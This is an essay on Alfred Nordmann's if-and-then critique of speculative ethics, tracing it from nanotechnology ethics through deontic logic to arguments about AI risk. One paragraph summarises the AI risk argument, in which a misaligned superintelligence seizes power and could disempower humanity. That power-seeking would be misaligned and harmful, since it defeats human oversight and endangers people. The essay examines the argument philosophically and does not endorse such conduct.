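# The if-and-then critique of speculative ethics and arguments about AI risk

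## Where the objection came from and what it is aimed at

The if-and-then critique is an objection to one way of arguing about future technology. The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann made it in *If and Then* (2007), a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology. He had noticed that writers on the subject repeatedly started a sentence with a technology that might one day exist and ended it with a consequence that needs attention right away. One of his examples concerns molecular manufacturing, which means building things by placing atoms exactly where you want them. If this becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, the argument goes, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise our economies. Someone who argues this way moves from a possibility to a need for action without giving any reason to think the possibility will come true.

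A statement of the form "if A, then B" is a conditional, and there is nothing wrong with conditionals as such. Nordmann objects when an argument drops the "if" by the time it reaches the "then", which he calls foreshortening the conditional. He calls the resulting debate speculative ethics, meaning moral debate about the effects of a technology whose arrival nobody has shown to be credible.

People now make arguments of the same form about artificial intelligence. If companies build machines far more capable than humans, those machines might escape our control, so governments and researchers should act today. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes much the same complaint about this reasoning as Nordmann made about nanotechnology. It objects that a speculative assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that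 can do most of the intellectual work people do) turns into a given, and then constrains every other policy choice. If the complaint is right, some of the money and lawmaking aimed at AI catastrophe rests on an assumption that only seems established because of how the argument is worded, but if it's wrong, the people repeating it are dismissing a warning. It could also be right about some arguments and wrong about others.

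### Nanotechnology and its ethicists

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is about the width of ten hydrogen atoms. Governments were spending heavily on the field in the early 2000s. *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003) put worldwide government spending at $432 million in 1997 and just under $3 billion in 2003, with national activities in at least 35 countries. In the United States, federal funding rose from $464 million in 2001 to $1.35 billion in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

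The promises were large too. Roco, an official at the US National Science Foundation, repeated a forecast that products relying on nanotechnology would be worth more than $1 trillion a year by 2015. Adam Keiper noted in his New Atlantis essay *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007) that the National Cancer Institute gave nanotechnology a key role in its plan to "eliminate suffering and death from cancer" by 2015. Staff at the National Science Foundation predicted that biology, computing and cognitive science would converge at the nanoscale and allow radical enhancement of the human body.

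Part of the trouble was that "nanotechnology" referred to two very different things. The first, which made up most of the actual research, was materials science on particles and coatings for cosmetics, stain-resistant clothes and antibacterial food containers. The second was Eric Drexler's 1980s vision of personal factories the size of a microwave oven and tiny machines that repair cells. Keiper reported that, as of early 2007, no federal research money had gone to the second kind, though a National Research Council report had just recommended some experiments. López (2004) argued in *Bridging the Gaps* that writers on nanotechnology were borrowing narrative elements from science fiction to connect what was technically possible with what they had promised.

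In 2003, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer, of the University of Toronto, published a paper urging readers to "mind the gap" between the science of nanotechnology and its ethics. They wrote that "as the science leaps ahead, the ethics lags behind", and that only closing this gap immediately would avoid a moratorium on deploying nanomaterials. They had a point. Keiper quotes the chemist Vicki Colvin, whose team had looked in 2002 for toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials and found none, though the field had more than 12,000 citations a year.

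Congress wrote a similar concern into law in November of the same year. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required the national programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns as the technology developed. It singled out the enhancement of human intelligence and "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", but that clause did not mention factory workers inhaling nanoparticles. Superhuman AI was therefore on the official agenda of nanotechnology ethics from the start, in a bill that passed the House by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate unanimously.

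Nanoethics became a field because it had funding and a mandate. Roco estimated that the US programme was already spending about $30 million a year on research with societal and educational implications, including some student fellowships. University centres, think tanks and advocacy groups followed, and a journal called *NanoEthics* published its first issue in early 2007. Its editor, John Weckert, admitted in the opening editorial that it was "not clear that the issues will be new in any interesting sense". Keiper thought the nanoethicists had started before their subject existed, and he compared the field unfavourably with bioethics, whose founders in the 1960s were studying existing medical practices.

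In *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones describes meeting Nordmann at a small castle outside Edinburgh, where a European working group on the ethics of human enhancement was holding its first session. According to Jones, Nordmann opened by saying he wasn't really in favour of studying the ethics of human enhancement at all. He was still willing to think about the future, but he wanted evidence about the "if" first. He wanted historians and statisticians to assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis that technology advances exponentially, and a scientific academy to report on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. He also wanted scientists to find the courage to distinguish in public between what is physically possible and what engineers can actually build.

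Two years after the 2007 paper, Nordmann returned to the subject with Arie Rip, who studies science policy at the University of Twente. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) reported that the gap of 2003 had closed, with a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports now in print. But they argued that a new gap had opened, because most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists were worrying about the privacy of thoughts that nano-enabled devices might read out of the brain. They mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, an electrical treatment that doctors use for Parkinson's disease and that can also alter a patient's mood or even personality.

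The literature was probably more mixed than its critics made it sound. Nordmann and Rip didn't count how many of the 100-odd papers were futuristic, so "most" is their judgement. Keiper, reading the same literature in 2007, also complained about writers who slid from current science to futurists' furthest speculations. But he sorted the field's concerns into four groups, and two of them (safety, and who gets access to the technology) included ordinary near-term questions.

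The sceptics' instincts about the technology itself proved fairly sound. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $731 billion in revenue from nano-enabled products in 2012, which makes the trillion-dollar forecast seem less far-fetched, although Keiper had warned that firms defined the "nanotechnology market" as broadly as they could. But the products were mostly things like faster processors, lighter car parts and sunscreen. Nobody had a factory the size of a microwave oven, and the age of abundance had not arrived.

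### Why talk about the future counts as an act

Nordmann and Rip also observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it. Such debate benefits the promoters because when a philosopher discusses who should have access to immortality, the discussion makes immortality sound like something on its way.

This approach comes from science studies, the social research on how people and institutions produce scientific knowledge and technology. Its practitioners treat a statement about the future as an act with effects in the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. They study how people use a forecast now to win resources, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty, rather than whether it will come true. One of their examples is Al Gore's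 phrase "information superhighway", which gave the internet momentum by making it sound like the next road that had to be built. Similarly, a laboratory that has no product yet can use the promise of a therapy to attract investors, who have little else to go on.

Several writers have applied the idea to AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies essays about AGI, drawing on research into how promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is harsher. It argues that AGI is less a product of scientific progress than of financial and political agendas, and that its promoters present imagined futures as if they were factual knowledge.

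Analyzing what a forecast does for the person making it can't show whether the forecast is false, because a company can raise money on a prediction that turns out to be correct. Brown and Michael are also careful not to take forecasts at face value, pointing out that many futures promised in the past never came about.

The sociology is also in some tension with Nordmann's own objection. He says that speculative ethicists dwell on remote possibilities, but if promises attract money and talent, enough talk about a remote technology might make it less remote. Nordmann partly concedes this when he discusses Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He writes that the computer industry used it as a roadmap and so made it roughly true for some decades. He objects instead to people who treat it as a law of nature and history and extend it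 to all technology.

### Who the objection is for

Nordmann makes three objections to speculative ethics. The first is that its conclusions depend on an "if" that nobody has properly supported. The second is that debates about incredible futures use up scarce ethical concern while present developments go unexamined. The third is that some of the questions are unintelligible, because we have no standpoint from which to judge what it would be like to be something other than what we are.

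Answering one of the three charges does not necessarily answer the others. Strong evidence that a technology is coming would answer the charge about the "if", but a critic could still hold that the debate about it was crowding out something more important, or that its central terms made no sense.

Nordmann explicitly aims his critique at both advocates and opponents of human enhancement, though he could easily be mistaken for a conservative who dislikes enhancement and wants to silence its advocates. In a footnote he directs the critique "with equal force" at opponents who write long arguments against enhancement technologies, since by arguing at such length they accept that the technologies are on their way. He calls these debates "future friendly" even where the participants reject that future with moral outrage. Applied to AI, the critique would cover both the executive who promises that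 superhuman machines will cure every disease and the campaigner who says they will kill everyone, provided that each takes the machines' arrival for granted.

He exempts quite a lot from his critique. Cosmetic surgery and Viagra raise proper ethical questions, he says, because their effects are available today. He accepts warnings about global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real. He also has no objection to far-fetched scenarios when philosophers use them as Descartes used his evil demon, to learn something about ourselves without believing the scenarios.

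AI was among Nordmann's targets from the beginning. His list of if-and-then sentences includes the claim that if machines come to act more and more on their own, legislators must rewrite criminal law so that courts can hold a machine responsible for a crime. Later in the paper he criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well turn out to be false, so it is important to consider the alternative, intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. That reading is somewhat uncharitable, because although Bostrom does treat the two opposite assumptions alike, he concludes only that the possibility deserves consideration. Nordmann replies that we should instead seek better information about current technical programmes, but much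 less of it was available in 2007 than is now.

Bostrom later became one of the best-known writers on the danger from superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. The basic AI risk argument is that developers may build a superintelligence and may not know how to make it pursue the ends they intend. Power would probably be useful to a misaligned superintelligence whatever its ends, and people might be unable to stop it from taking that power. The argument concludes that it could kill or permanently disempower humanity, so we should work on preventing this now.

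In their review of the assumptions behind AI risk scenarios, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that concerns about AI risk were once confined to science fiction and now shape serious debate. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are among those voicing these concerns, which also have plenty of critics.

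On the surface this argument fits Nordmann's pattern closely, moving from "may" at the start to "now" at the end. But it contains three "ifs": someone has to build the superintelligence, it has to be misaligned, and people have to fail to stop it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so a defender of the argument has to support each separately.

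## How the "if" drops out of an argument about the future

Someone arguing about a future technology can have poor evidence for the "if", or can word the argument so that nobody thinks to ask for evidence. When Nordmann accuses people of foreshortening a conditional, he is mostly objecting to the wording. He defines a foreshortened conditional as one that presents a technology as a remote possibility at the start of the sentence and as "something inevitable" by the end. He adds in a footnote that people also foreshorten a conditional when they skip over present conditions, because only those conditions determine whether the "if" is true or could become true.

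One of his smaller examples comes from a 1999 publication of the US National Science and Technology Council. Its author mentions the claim that nanobiology will let people live longer. In the next sentence he treats the claim as fact, stating that longer lifetimes "will mean more people on Earth", and in the one after that he asks how many more people the planet can sustain.

### The immortality example

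Nordmann's main example is the hope of escaping death. Several decades ago, people with this hope talked about cryonics, which means freezing a body so that future medicine might revive it. Nordmann recalls that public debate about the ethics of this hardly went beyond wishing the customers well. Then people began to place the same hope in nanotechnology, and ethicists began to ask whether there would be a right of access to immortality. In his view, the subject became respectable mainly because of the word "nano".

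He starts from a conditional that he calls "true and perfectly legitimate": if we ever could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether keeping immortality from people amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that researchers can conquer ageing "within some relevant period of time" is complicit in murder, so we must all support the research, however remote its chances.

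The original conditional only raised a question about murder, while the new version treats the answer as settled. The person accused has also changed from someone who had the treatment and refused to share it to someone who doubts a forecast, which withholds nothing from anybody. The new version also adds a duty to support research. A duty to share an existing cure doesn't imply a duty to invent one, just as the duty to keep your promises doesn't oblige you to make any.

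Nordmann doesn't name anyone who made the accusation in quite those words. His closest example is Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing and said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. The online magazine Cato Unbound introduced an essay by de Grey as arguing that we have a duty to "fight aging to the death". De Grey could defend that position without a foreshortened conditional, by saying that ageing kills people today, that research has some chance of delaying it, and that we should therefore pay for the research. The chance of success is then a premise, and a sceptic who disputes it is just disagreeing with him about the science.

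### What follows from a conditional duty

Let A be the arrival of some technology and D whatever we would owe people once it arrived. Three arguments are easy to mistake for each other:

- The conditional duty: if A happens, we will owe D then.
- The forecast: A will happen, so we owe D.
- The early start: A may happen and D takes time, so we should start now.

The conditional duty needs only a moral premise about what would be right in a world with A, so you can accept it even if you think A is impossible. But adding that A is possible doesn't turn it into a duty for today, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation, explains why.

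Deontic logicians write O(D/A) for "we ought to do D, given A", and they call the step from there to a plain duty, O(D), detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out the most familiar rule, factual detachment, which lets us infer O(D) from O(D/A) and A. The rule requires A to be true, not merely possible. One of the Encyclopedia's examples can be used to show why. A neighbourhood has a rule against dogs. If there are no dogs, there should be no warning signs, but if there are dogs, there should be signs. If the street has no dogs but somebody might get one next year, it's true that dogs would call for signs and that dogs are possible, but nobody ought to put up a sign today, because the rules forbid signs when there are no dogs.

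Some logicians think that even the truth of A is not enough to justify detachment. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is in fact going to kill her. Unrestricted factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her. To block this, these logicians allow detachment only when A is settled, for instance because nobody can prevent it any more.

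This restriction matters for technology because people are usually still deciding whether to build the thing. Nordmann complains that a Guardian article on human enhancement, under a headline saying there was no stop button, made future technology look like an irresistible force of nature. He writes that it results from investment and from what people choose to take up. Unless the headline is right, we can't treat A as settled and move on to the duties of living with the technology, because we still have to ask whether to build it at all.

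Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, worked out a more careful rule. Their starting point is that duties change with time. Their heroine Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and ought to phone to say she's coming. Once it's settled that she hasn't bought the ticket, she ought not to phone. Their system lets you detach a duty to do D at a time t when four things are true:

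- O(D/A) holds.
- A is settled at t.
- D is still possible at t.
- A is "ethically sufficient" for D, which means roughly that no further fact would change whether D is obligatory.

They illustrate the need for the last condition with Riggs v. Palmer, in which a grandson murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The will was valid, which is normally a reason to pay out, but the murder made that reason insufficient, and the court refused him the money.

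Stating the dates reveals two gaps in the forecast argument. It needs evidence that A will happen, which is the gap Nordmann concentrates on, and it needs a reason to act before A happens. One example he gives is rewriting criminal law so that courts can hold machines responsible. Even if everyone knew that such machines would arrive in exactly 30 years, legislators who need two years to change a law could wait 28 years before starting. Even if A is certain, we don't have to act on it now unless the work takes a long time or doing it early has some other advantage.

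People who think the technology would be wonderful can try to argue without a forecast. They can use deontic detachment, the rule that if we ought to bring A about, and we ought to do D given A, then we ought to do D. For example, if we ought to defeat ageing, and a society that defeats ageing ought to plan for a larger population, then we ought to plan for one. But in Loewer and Belzer's system, nothing can be an actual duty unless it's possible to achieve, so anyone who says we ought to defeat ageing is committed to saying that we can.

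### Ten miners and a blind intersection

In a standard philosophical case, people who follow true conditionals about duty make a bad decision. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) describes ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with floodwater on the way. You don't know which shaft they are in, and you have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If you block the right shaft, everyone lives; if you block the wrong one, all ten drown; and if you block neither, the water divides and exactly one miner drowns.

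Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that you ought to block neither shaft and accept one death, and it's hard to disagree. But it also seems true that if the miners are in shaft A you ought to block shaft A, and that if they are in shaft B you ought to block shaft B. They are certainly in one or the other, so by ordinary logic you ought to block one of the shafts.

Logicians still argue about which step to blame. Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that you can solve the puzzle and keep the rule. Shaffer, in *Defusing the Miners Paradox*, argues that uncertainty about where the miners are cancels the apparent duty to block either shaft, so there was never a paradox. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) again treats modus ponens as invalid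 for sentences of this kind. It doesn't matter much here who is right, because they disagree about the logic, not about whether to gamble on a shaft.

What you should do depends on the odds. If p is the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A leads to 10 × (1 − p) deaths on average, while blocking neither shaft leads to one. So, if you only want to minimise expected deaths, blocking A is better than blocking neither when p is above 0.9. The conditional "if they are in A, block A" is true whatever the value of p, so you can't decide by it. Someone whose estimate of p drifts from 0.5 to 0.95 without any new evidence would wrongly block A, because at even odds that leads to five deaths on average instead of one.

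Still, a possibility can be worth acting on before it becomes probable. Kolodny and MacFarlane also mention a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, in which case the best choice, given all the facts, would be to speed straight through. The driver should slow down anyway. They add that if the hazard were only a mud puddle, the right choice would be different even at the same odds.

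The driver is reasoning in the form of an early start. A car may be coming and braking takes time, so the driver should brake now. This doesn't break any rule of detachment, because the condition for the duty to brake has changed to a real chance of a car, and that chance already exists. In Loewer and Belzer's terms, "A may happen" is settled today even though A isn't. But the argument needs more premises for ethical sufficiency, because the fact that something may happen hardly ever settles what we should do about it.

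### What an early start has to assume

At the intersection, the missing premises are so obvious that nobody states them. A crash would be very bad, slowing down takes a few seconds, braking works, and by the time the driver can see the other car it may be too late to brake. For a new technology, somebody has to argue for each corresponding premise. Let L be the harm we would prevent by starting now instead of later if A happens, and let c be the good we could do by spending the same effort elsewhere. Starting now makes sense when p × L is greater than c, where p now stands for the probability of A. If we could wait and lose nothing, L is zero, and we have no reason to hurry even if A is very likely.

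The nanotechnology debate contained an explicit argument of this type. Nordmann and Rip quote the editors of a 2007 collection on nanoethics, who wrote that even if advanced nanotechnology was a remote possibility, its scenarios were disruptive enough to "merit consideration". The editors thought being unprepared would be worse than raising irrelevant concerns. Their argument keeps the "if", since they say outright that the possibility may be remote. Nordmann and Rip answer that the editors have overlooked the opportunity cost, meaning the other ethical questions that the same people could have worked on. They are disputing a premise, because they think c is larger than the editors assumed. Settling that dispute would take evidence about how ethicists spend their time.

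Another premise, often unstated, is that work done now will fit the technology when it comes. Brey (2012) warns that speculations about future technology have often been "way off the mark", and that ethicists may therefore explore the wrong issues.

Human genetics gives some support to both sides. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones discuss a 1999 lecture by the geneticist Francis Collins, who imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010 taking a battery of genetic tests and receiving preventive drugs chosen to match the results. Medicine had not got that far by 2010. But the Human Genome Project had set aside five per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and health insurers might use genetic information. King and colleagues judge that this early work helped people write guidelines and laws, although the timetable was wrong. They are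 much more critical of "grey goo", the scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the world. They think it probably distracted ethicists from issues now being studied, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic.

The likely reason for the difference is that an insurer can misuse a genetic test whether or not doctors can prescribe drugs to match it, so rules about insurance were worth having even if Collins was wrong. Rules for self-replicating machines are useful only if someone builds the machines. The accuracy of the forecasts doesn't explain the difference, since neither future had arrived.

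### Four ways of losing the "if"

When premises like these are hard to support, a writer may be tempted to make them look unnecessary. Nordmann collected examples of writers doing this.

He thinks the most suggestive is the growth curve. Enthusiasts plot past progress on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, and extend the line until it reaches the capability they have in mind. They extrapolate both from the past to the future and from computer chips to technology in general. His example is workshop minutes that used a few years' progress in brain-controlled spelling devices to project that they would reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. He says the general curves have no standing among academic historians of technology, but also that the historians had mostly ignored them, and he wishes someone would publish a proper rebuttal. The case against the curves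 was therefore less developed in 2007 than his tone suggests.

Nordmann calls treating a new kind of technology as more of the old "conflation". The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had defended attempts to improve ourselves by pointing to ordinary inventions: "That's what agriculture is. That's what plumbing is. That's what clothes are." Nordmann replies that plumbing, like levers and eyeglasses, makes the world manageable for people with limited bodies, while the technologies in dispute would remove the limits. He claims that all known technology is like plumbing in this respect, then narrows the claim in a footnote to technology "known to and understood by me". Vaccination, which he groups with the familiar technologies, seems to be a problem for his claim because it changes the body.

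He doesn't need to draw the line, though, because wherever it falls, the existence of plumbing is no evidence that anyone can stop ageing. But Caplan may not have meant it as evidence, since he was discussing whether improving ourselves is wrong. spiked's *Can technology make us more or less human?* (2006) quotes him with approval and also calls much of the speculation "overexcited", so it's possible to accept the continuity and still doubt the forecast.

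Other writers confuse what physics allows with what people can build. Nordmann borrows an example from the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who distinguishes a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) that could pass for a human in conversation from a device that somebody could build. A table with a suitable reply to every possible message of 100 letters exists as a mathematical object, but it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Yet programs today hold convincing conversations without looking up replies in such a table. So pointing out the gap shows that an argument lacks a premise about engineering, not that the premise is false.

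Cryonics has the same gap. King and colleagues describe how Audrey Smith revived some hamsters in the 1950s after 50 to 70 minutes of freezing at −5 °C, but failed when she froze them for longer. In 1965 Robert Ettinger, a retired college teacher of maths and physics, published a book in which a tired old man dies, sleeps through the ages and wakes to be made young again. No law of nature obviously forbids such a revival. But when King and colleagues wrote, nobody could even cool a whole human body to the glass-like state that avoids damage from ice. In remarks that Soft Machines published, Nordmann protested that as a citizen he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that doesn't contradict a few laws of nature.

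The last way to drop the "if" is to shift the burden of proof to the doubter. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested in 2006 that much opposition to human enhancement may come from status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for the way things are. Nordmann takes this as a demand that people who won't prepare for enhancement justify themselves, and compares it to creationists asking biologists for absolute proof. The comparison seems unfair, because Bostrom and Ord were asking whether enhancement would be good, and you can test people's answers to that for bias without predicting anything.

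### How far the charge holds

Nordmann doesn't treat all if-and-then sentences alike. James Moor and John Weckert wrote in 2004 that somebody might in theory use nanotechnology to tap a person's brain, and Nordmann grants that they put it "in a highly qualified hypothetical manner". He is harsher about a 2006 conference where lawyers and data-protection experts discussed the privacy of brain images, assuming that the most extravagant claims in neuroscience were true. The worry was much the same in both cases, so the if-and-then form can't be what makes an argument bad.

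Wording is also weak evidence about the reasoning behind it. Nordmann faults James Wilsdon, of the think tank Demos, for half a sentence in a newspaper that described enhancement technologies as moving from science fiction into the laboratory and eventually the marketplace. He has a better case against a book that Wilsdon edited with Paul Miller, because there he looks at what the editors recommend. They raise the question of hype and then make three practical suggestions, none of which is to find out what the technology will be able to do. But one of the three is to pay attention to performance enhancers in schools. That suggestion still stands when the "if" is put back into the argument, because Nordmann himself lists "memory-doping" among existing technologies.

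The philosopher Rebecca Roache, whom Nordmann and Rip cite as a promoter of speculative ethics, replied to Nordmann in 2008. She concentrates on his complaint that speculation squanders ethical concern. In a note, she acknowledges that he also objects that if-and-then arguments make scenarios look more probable than they are. She says she will ignore this objection because it isn't by itself a compelling case against speculation in ethics.

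She is right on that narrow point. The remedy for an exaggerated probability is a better estimate, and a geologist who overstates the chance of an earthquake hasn't given us a reason to stop thinking about earthquakes. But her own proposal makes the complaint hard to set aside. She wants ethicists to focus on maximising what is most valuable, and she points out that cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. That analysis weighs outcomes by their probability, so inflating a probability distorts the result, as when the rescuer at the mine drifts from 0.5 to 0.95.

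Grunwald, who takes up the same dispute, argues that because ethics depends on assumptions about the future, it also depends on examining what we can know about them. We may be able to know very little. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out that people commonly define a risk as probability multiplied by impact, and that for an early technology the probabilities can be "sheer unknowns". Roache could answer that some outcomes are so bad that exaggerating their probability makes no difference to what we should do. That may be true, but she would have to show it case by case, taking the probabilities into account.

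She also cannot easily separate the complaint about exaggeration from the complaint about wasted ethical concern. Concern about a remote technology is wasted only if the technology is less likely, or matters less, than the people worrying about it believed. If they overestimated it because somebody dropped an "if", the exaggeration she set aside is a cause of the waste she wanted to discuss.

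## What separates a warning from speculation

A driver at a blind intersection is right to slow down even though there probably isn't a car coming. So a critic of speculative ethics can't reject every argument that starts from a possibility, and needs some way to distinguish the driver's reasoning from a demand that we prepare for immortality. Nordmann comes closest to explaining how he draws this distinction when he discusses global warming.

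### Why Nordmann accepts warnings about the climate

His example is the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. It has the same form as the sentences he complains about, and its consequence is just as dramatic. But he observes that people responded by asking whether they had reason to believe the trend would continue and whether they could do anything to stop it, and nobody used the claim to start a debate about the ethics of life under water. Scientists can look for answers to both questions because they are about the present and the past.

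Nordmann points to several other differences. The climate warning doesn't assume that anyone will acquire a new capability or make a breakthrough in basic science. The people who wanted action had to produce evidence of the threat. And once politicians and the public were persuaded, they began looking for specific ways to slow the warming, although he doubts they were doing enough.

The Dutch sentence is a poor forecast. The sea is rising by a few millimetres a year, so if that trend continued, it would be 10 or 20 centimetres higher after a few decades, and much of the country already lies below sea level behind dykes. The mistake doesn't weaken his case, because you would discover it by asking what the trend supports.

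He is less convincing when he treats the absence of an ethics for a flooded world as a good sign. Dutch engineers have to decide how high to build their dykes, and people on low-lying islands have good reason to ask where they would go. These are questions about the "then", and they are sensible once there is good evidence for the "if". His contrast works better as an argument that evidence should come before preparation.

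People can also treat a future as an "if" for too long. In *Responsibility through Anticipation*, a long reply to Nordmann, Urueña (2022) mentions climate change as a case where people do harm by treating a future as abstract when they should see it as imminent.

### What else he allows

Nordmann is happy for philosophers to discuss enhanced humans if the point is to learn about ourselves. He suggests asking people whether, given the choice, they would pick roughly the body and mind they have now. Stories about immortality or thought-controlled machines can make that question more vivid, and nobody needs to predict whether such machines will exist. The discussion might also suggest research that psychologists could do today, such as following cosmetic surgery patients for years to see how deep and lasting the benefits are.

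More surprisingly, he also allows that we can recognise a "reasonable extrapolation" without examining the imagined future, for instance by noticing that it underlies research that somebody is funding now. We can criticise a life-extension programme without deciding whether tiny robots that repair cells are more plausible than better public health. If biomedical researchers already think of cells as factories whose machinery breaks and can be repaired, that picture challenges how we understand ourselves, and we can question it today.

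The funding criterion is easy to misuse. If funding were enough to make a scenario reasonable, a laboratory could make its own scenario reasonable by raising money for it. Funding shows that people are doing something now that may deserve scrutiny, but it's weak evidence that they will succeed. Nordmann probably means only that the current work may deserve scrutiny, since he says the scenario's plausibility doesn't matter, though his phrase "reasonable extrapolation" suggests that he treats funding as evidence of success.

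Both allowances fit his proposal that ethicists should stop asking what the future will bring and ask instead, "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" He thinks they have no good standard for judging whatever future they predict. They could appeal to a fixed human nature, which he finds historically implausible. They could use today's standards, which may mean nothing to people in that future, or claim to know what is good for those people, which is paternalistic. They could also decline to judge.

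With the new question, people can judge a promise by what they know and value now. They can ask how credible the promise is, whether the technology would solve a problem that people acknowledge, and why it requires them to change.

The new question, why we should accept something, suits promises better than threats, because nobody asks us to accept a threat such as a flood. We can still ask the developers of a dangerous technology why we should accept their project, given what might go wrong. But that still requires us to look ahead and consider what might go wrong.

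### Preparing without predicting

In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argues that we can be prepared for the future without trying to know what it will be like. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and pilots practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm. Learner drivers are taught that when a ball rolls into the street, a child may run after it. In his view, they are all preparing for accidents in the world as we know it rather than forecasting a new one. They know these accidents can happen because "versions of these events have happened before".

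He therefore distinguishes two senses of "the future". In the trivial sense, it is a later moment in the world we already know, even if it is years away. In the non-trivial sense, it is a new era, with technologies that don't exist yet and people whose values have changed through living with them. Rising sea levels belong to the trivial future, while mind-reading machines belong to the non-trivial one because they depend on a series of breakthroughs that haven't happened.

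Nordmann has three complaints about trying to anticipate a non-trivial future:

- The task is incoherent, because we would need to know how society and its people will develop between now and then.
- It encourages the illusion that we can control history, which is a haphazard product of intentions, accidents and politics.
- It can stop us from noticing what is going on around us. His example is fracking, an old idea that crept up on policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

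The line between the two futures is blurrier than he suggests. Planes have hit buildings, and nuclear reactors have had accidents, but the firefighters are training for a combination of the two that has no clear precedent. If that still counts as the world as we know it, it's hard to say how many new elements a scenario can contain before it belongs to another world. He also says nobody can know whether climate change will have become catastrophic by a given date, because that belongs to the non-trivial future. Yet the prospect of catastrophe is a large part of why people worry about rising seas.

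Urueña objects that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow, because he treats it as a weak form of prediction. People also construct scenarios to choose a goal and plan towards it, or to compare several possible futures so that no single one seems inevitable. They can also study the scenarios that others are promoting, and ask who benefits from them and what assumptions they are based on. Nordmann himself recommends this last activity, which he calls "vision assessment", so part of the disagreement is just about the word "anticipation".

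But Urueña also thinks that Nordmann's warnings apply beyond speculative ethics. Suppose a planner asks which nanotechnologies we should promote if we want sustainable cities. The question already assumes that nanotechnology should be developed and that the problem needs a technical solution. Urueña concludes that people who ask "what if" questions have to examine the "ifs" themselves. The reply is only partly reassuring about the illusion of control, because planning towards a goal can produce that illusion, depending on how rigidly the planners treat the goal.

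### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar took up the problem for AI in 2025. He defends anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify the moral problems of a new technology early enough to influence how people build it. He agrees with much of the criticism. Our record of predicting complex social change is poor, and writers about the future often slip into technological determinism, the view that a technology's inner properties settle its social effects, whatever people and institutions do. But he thinks that waiting can be worse, because some harms may arrive before anyone can develop a remedy. According to Lazar, looking ahead is especially worthwhile under four conditions:

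- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- The gap between a discovery and its use across society could be short.
- The possible outcomes vary widely, from very good to very bad.
- We have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

He thinks AI meets all four, though he grants that the second is contentious, because new technologies often take a long time to become products. He answers that much of society already runs on software from companies that do or fund AI research, so a new model can reach an enormous number of people through an ordinary update.

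On the fourth condition, he contrasts AI with nanotechnology and cloning, where ethicists could mostly only advise on whether scientists should go ahead. AI developers can build safeguards into the system itself. The contrast seems a little overstated, because a manufacturer can also redesign a nanoparticle to make it less toxic.

Lazar's main example of success is the research on algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems would make biased decisions about people if organisations used them carelessly, and proposed ways to reduce the bias. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared, and Lazar gives the researchers much of the credit. He may well be right, but the harm would also be smaller than feared if the original warnings had been exaggerated. To tell which explanation is correct, you would need to check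 whether people changed particular systems because of the research.

Lazar proposes limiting anticipation to the technological horizon, his term for the possible futures we can understand reasonably well from present AI and present institutions. If you let the institutions vary freely as well, you have to invent a whole society before you can say what AI would do to it. If you imagine an AI system unrelated to existing ones, little constrains your speculation, and you have no way to influence the system short of stopping AI research altogether.

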